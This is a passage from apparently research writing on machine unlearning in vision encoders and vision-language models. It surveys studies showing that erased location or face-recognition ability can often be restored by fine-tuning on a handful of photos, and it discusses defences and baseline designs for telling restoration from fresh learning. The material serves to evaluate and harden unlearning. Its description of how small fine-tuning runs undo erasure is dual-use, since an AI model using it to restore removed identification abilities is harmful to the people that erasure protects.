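An older and much larger experiment avoids the overlap between training and test places. For *OpenStreetView-5M*, Astruc, Dufour and colleagues (2024) collected 5.1 million street views from 225 countries and territories and kept every training photo at least 1 km from every test photo. They trained a small neural network to predict coordinates from the embeddings of a small CLIP encoder, and they either froze the encoder, fine-tuned part of it, or fine-tuned all of it.

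| Trainable part of the encoder | Right country | Right region | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 7.0% | 2,992 km |
| LoRA matrices | 36.7% | 6.4% | 2,760 km |
| Last block | 46.7% | 12.9% | 2,372 km |
| Whole encoder | 54.9% | 19.1% | 2,085 km |

Fine-tuning improved the predictions even far from any training photo, so it must have taught the encoder something more general than individual streets.

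But a better readout raised country accuracy just as much with the encoder still frozen. When Astruc and colleagues trained the small network to choose among 222 countries and territories instead of predicting coordinates, it was right for 56.3% of the photos. A network that first chose a grid cell and then a position within it reached 60.8%. Copying the location of the most similar training photo, which requires no training, gave the right country 49.3% of the time. An evaluator who compared a frozen encoder using the coordinate network with a fine-tuned one using a country classifier would credit fine-tuning with a gain that came partly from the classifier.

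The fine-tuning method also matters. In Los Angeles, LoRA raised accuracy by about 40 points over the linear classifier, but here it added only one point to country accuracy. A test that used only LoRA could therefore greatly underestimate how much location information an erased encoder can regain.

Fine-tuning can even make location harder to recover by some methods. Astruc and colleagues' best model, which combined several improvements, identified the correct country for 68.0% of photos with its own prediction network. Looking up the most similar training photo gave the correct country for 54.9%, compared with 64.5% for the same encoder before fine-tuning. A relearning test should use both a prediction network and a similarity lookup.

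### Does a head start in geography last?

Locatelli and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders to name the country where a landmark photo was taken, to see whether readable location helps with fine-tuning. They used 3,992 photos from 51 countries, with at most 100 per country, including about 2,800 for training and 400 for testing. ViT-large learned from labelled images, and ViT-MAE-large is a masked autoencoder. The R² comes from the linear probes for landmarks before fine-tuning.

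| Encoder | R² before | Country accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-large | 0.72 | 36% |
| DINOv2-giant | 0.48 | 32% |
| DINOv2-large | 0.44 | 29% |
| ViT-large | 0.26 | 23% |
| ViT-MAE-large | 0.11 | 15% |

The encoders rank in the same order in both columns. With only 400 test photos, the gap between CLIP-large and DINOv2-giant could easily be chance, but the gap between CLIP-large and ViT-MAE-large is too large to be chance. Fine-tuning on a few thousand photos did not make up for a lack of geographic information at the start.

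A longer run might have narrowed the gap. Each encoder went through the training photos five times, or about 870 steps. CLIP and DINOv2 reached their best validation loss within 400 steps and went on to fit their training photos almost perfectly. ViT-MAE-large ended with a training loss of 2.34, compared with 3.93 for giving all 51 countries the same probability, so it was probably still far from fully trained.

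We also can't use this result to predict how an erased CLIP would do when fine-tuned. ViT-MAE-large was trained entirely differently from CLIP, and may be worse at reading signs or telling building styles apart as well as at geography. An erased CLIP would start with a similarly low R² but keep most of these other abilities, so it might learn countries much faster.

### How quickly unlearned models recover

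Most experiments on relearning concern faces or image classes. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* reports the most detailed one for a VLM, which tested 13 methods of making Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget three public figures. The researchers then fine-tuned each unlearned model on photos of those three people, using the original model's answers as labels, and asked it to name people in new photos.

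The table shows seven of the methods. In each cell, the first number is the share of photos in which the model named the forgotten person, and the second is the same share for seven other people it was supposed to still recognize. The retraining did not include those seven people. Before unlearning, the shares were 77% and 81%.

| Method (what it changes) | No retraining | 12 photos | 120 photos | 300 photos |
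|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAZOR (parts of the vision encoder) | 6% / 40% | 78% / 83% | 90% / 86% | 95% / 21% |
| HFRU, wrong labels only (vision encoder) | 0% / 91% | 1% / 85% | 3% / 88% | 82% / 58% |
| HFRU, full version (vision encoder) | 0% / 99% | 16% / 100% | 8% / 99% | 97% / 47% |
| SLUG (one layer) | 4% / 21% | 87% / 82% | 97% / 89% | 97% / 60% |
| MMUnlearner (selected weights) | 0% / 87% | 0% / 86% | 0% / 98% | 45% / 88% |
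| UNDIAL (all weights) | 0% / 3% | 15% / 65% | 19% / 71% | 96% / 66% |
| NPO (all weights) | 0% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Fine-tuning on twelve photos, about four per person, reversed RAZOR and SLUG almost completely. After SLUG, the same photos also raised accuracy on the seven other people from 21% to 82%. A capable model might learn three faces from four photos each, but it can't have learned the other seven people's names from photos of somebody else. SLUG must have suppressed the naming of people in general, and a little practice at naming anyone brought it back. UNDIAL shows the same pattern, with a rise from 3% to 65%.

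The results with 300 photos are harder to interpret. After the full version of HFRU, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the forgotten people from almost zero to 97%, while its accuracy on the others fell from 99% to 47%. The model could easily have learned the three faces afresh, since 100 photos per person are plenty for that. The experiment didn't include a comparison model that had never been trained on these people, so it can't show whether fine-tuning recovered the old knowledge or taught it again.

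After NPO, the model could name hardly anyone, which may explain some of NPO's apparent resistance to relearning, the highest in the table. MMUnlearner is a better example of resistance because the model could still name most of the people it wasn't meant to forget. Even so, retraining on half of the available photos (600) raised the model's accuracy on the forgotten people to 84%.

The form of the question also affects the result. After the full version of HFRU and fine-tuning on 12 photos, the model named the forgotten people only 16% of the time. When asked whether the photo showed that person, however, it said yes 61% of the time, up from 4%. The correct answer was always yes, so part of this increase may come from a greater tendency to agree.

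It is uncertain how well these results carry over to geography, because erasing all countries affects far more of what an encoder does than forgetting three people does. But two of the three methods that changed only the vision encoder still worked after fine-tuning on 120 photos, so quick recovery isn't inevitable.

### Can unrelated training bring it back?

A developer who fine-tunes an erased encoder on unrelated photos, for example to recognise dishes, might restore the location information by accident. Results from other models suggest that this could happen with some unlearning methods.

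In the same experiment on faces, the researchers also retrained the unlearned models on pictures from PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of ordinary subjects such as dogs and guitars. They conclude that this retraining mainly harms what the model was meant to keep and doesn't restore what it forgot. With 200 pictures, however, the model unlearned with UNDIAL went from 0% to 27% accuracy on the forgotten people, and from 3% to 97% on the others. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal vectors for the forgotten material, had left accuracy on the forgotten people at 46%, and retraining raised it to 71%. Neither version of HFRU became noticeably less effective.

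Abilities that a model loses by accident can also return. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) trained a model on one task after another. After training on counting, the model described a photo of a bed with "There is 1 pillows in this image." After later training on questions about medical images, it again mentioned the white bed and its tan headboard. The paper describes the earlier loss as a change in how the model answers, not a loss of the concepts. A VLM that has learned not to name countries could similarly start naming them again after further fine-tuning.

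For image classifiers, recovery may not require any photos. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) tested classifiers that had unlearned one image class. The researchers froze the encoder and retrained only the final classification layer, using random vectors in place of photos. For several unlearning methods, the classifier recognised the forgotten class again and stayed accurate on the others. Because the encoder did not change, it must have retained the information. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Siddiqui and colleagues, which reversed the unlearning of individual examples by fine-tuning only on the data that the model was supposed to remember.

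A class is particularly easy to hide at a classifier's final layer, because unlearning can lower the score for "cat" without changing how the encoder represents cats. A location probe on CLIP's embeddings bypasses any such layer, so it would find this kind of leftover information before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning matters more for information that no probe can find at first.

### Defences against relearning

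*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports one of the strongest defences against relearning in a VLM. After unlearning, the model correctly answered 29.3% of questions about the forgotten visual knowledge, and retraining on 20% of the forgotten data raised this only to 30.6%. Retraining on more data recovered more knowledge, so the defence slows relearning but doesn't prevent it.

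Another approach moves the weights back towards an untrained state. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes the model's weights with random ones. If each round replaced 1% of every weight with a random value, about 37% of the original weight would remain after 100 rounds. The model then has to relearn the forgotten material almost from scratch, but its other abilities would also suffer unless the training keeps restoring them. This would be a serious problem for geography, which shares many features with other tasks.

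A defence can also change how the embeddings are arranged. Dehghani and colleagues describe Spotter, which scatters the embeddings of a forgotten class so that a few examples no longer reveal where the rest are. Scattering the embeddings of Brazilian photos might make the photos harder to recognise from a handful of examples, but it would also harm image search by separating similar Brazilian streets.

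Geography would be a harder test for these defences. A company that unlearns a person's private details can hope that an attacker has few examples of them, but millions of photos with coordinates are available. If fine-tuning on 12 photos were enough to bring location back, a defence that multiplied that number by 100 could still fail, because 1,200 photos are easy to get.

### Telling restoration from fresh learning

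Relearning alone is weak evidence that an erasure failed, so a test should measure how much training relearning takes. A suitable measure is the smallest number of labelled photos that fine-tuning needs to reach a chosen score on photos from new areas. Another is the number of training steps.

To interpret how much fine-tuning it takes to recover location, a researcher needs to run the same fine-tuning on three encoders: the original, the one with geography erased, and one that never learned geography. Suppose the target is to name the right country for 40% of new photos. The numbers below are invented.

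| Encoder | Photos needed if erasure hid location | Photos needed if erasure removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 500 |
| Erased | 800 | 16,000 |
| Never learned geography | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The original encoder still needs 500 photos, because the new classifier has to learn which embeddings belong to which country. If the erased encoder needs 800 photos, only 4% as many as the encoder without geography, most of the information must have survived in some form. If it needs 16,000, or 80% as many, little useful information was left.

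A single target can be misleading, so a study should publish the whole learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of photos. All three encoders may do badly with a few dozen photos and well with several million, so the difference would be visible only in between. Each encoder also needs the same type of classifier, a search for its own best learning rate, and several runs with different random seeds. Otherwise the curves might differ only because the chosen settings suited one encoder.

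Some researchers already use part of this design. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned language models on the forgotten text and compared how quickly they learned it with how quickly a model retrained without that text did. The paper's method slowed relearning more than older methods did, but the retrained model learned the text even more slowly. Dehghani and colleagues likewise subtract the score of a classifier that never saw the forgotten class. Only some of the unlearning methods were easier to reverse than this baseline. Without the baseline, the researchers would have counted some general ability to learn new classes as a failure of unlearning.

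The third encoder is the hardest to obtain for geography. One could get a classifier that has never seen cats by training it again without the cat photos, but getting a version of CLIP without geography would mean removing almost every outdoor photo. The encoder must also match CLIP in its other abilities. If it were worse at reading signs, it would learn countries more slowly, and the erasure would look less effective than it was. ViT-MAE-large would be a poor choice for the same reason.

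A more practical version would cover a single country. One could train two small CLIP-style encoders, one on a full dataset and one on the same dataset without photos or captions from Brazil. One would then erase Brazil from the first and compare how many labelled photos each needs to recognise Brazil. The second encoder would still recognise palm trees and Portuguese text, having learned them from other countries' data, and so should the first after a good erasure. This would be a fair test of erasing one country, but not of erasing geography as a whole.

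One could also use the same encoders to test whether unrelated training restores location information. One would fine-tune each one to recognise dog breeds, then freeze it and train a new probe to detect Brazilian photos. If probe accuracy improved much more for the erased encoder than for the one that never saw Brazil, the extra improvement could hardly have come from information in the dog photos, so the fine-tuning must have uncovered information that the erasure had hidden.
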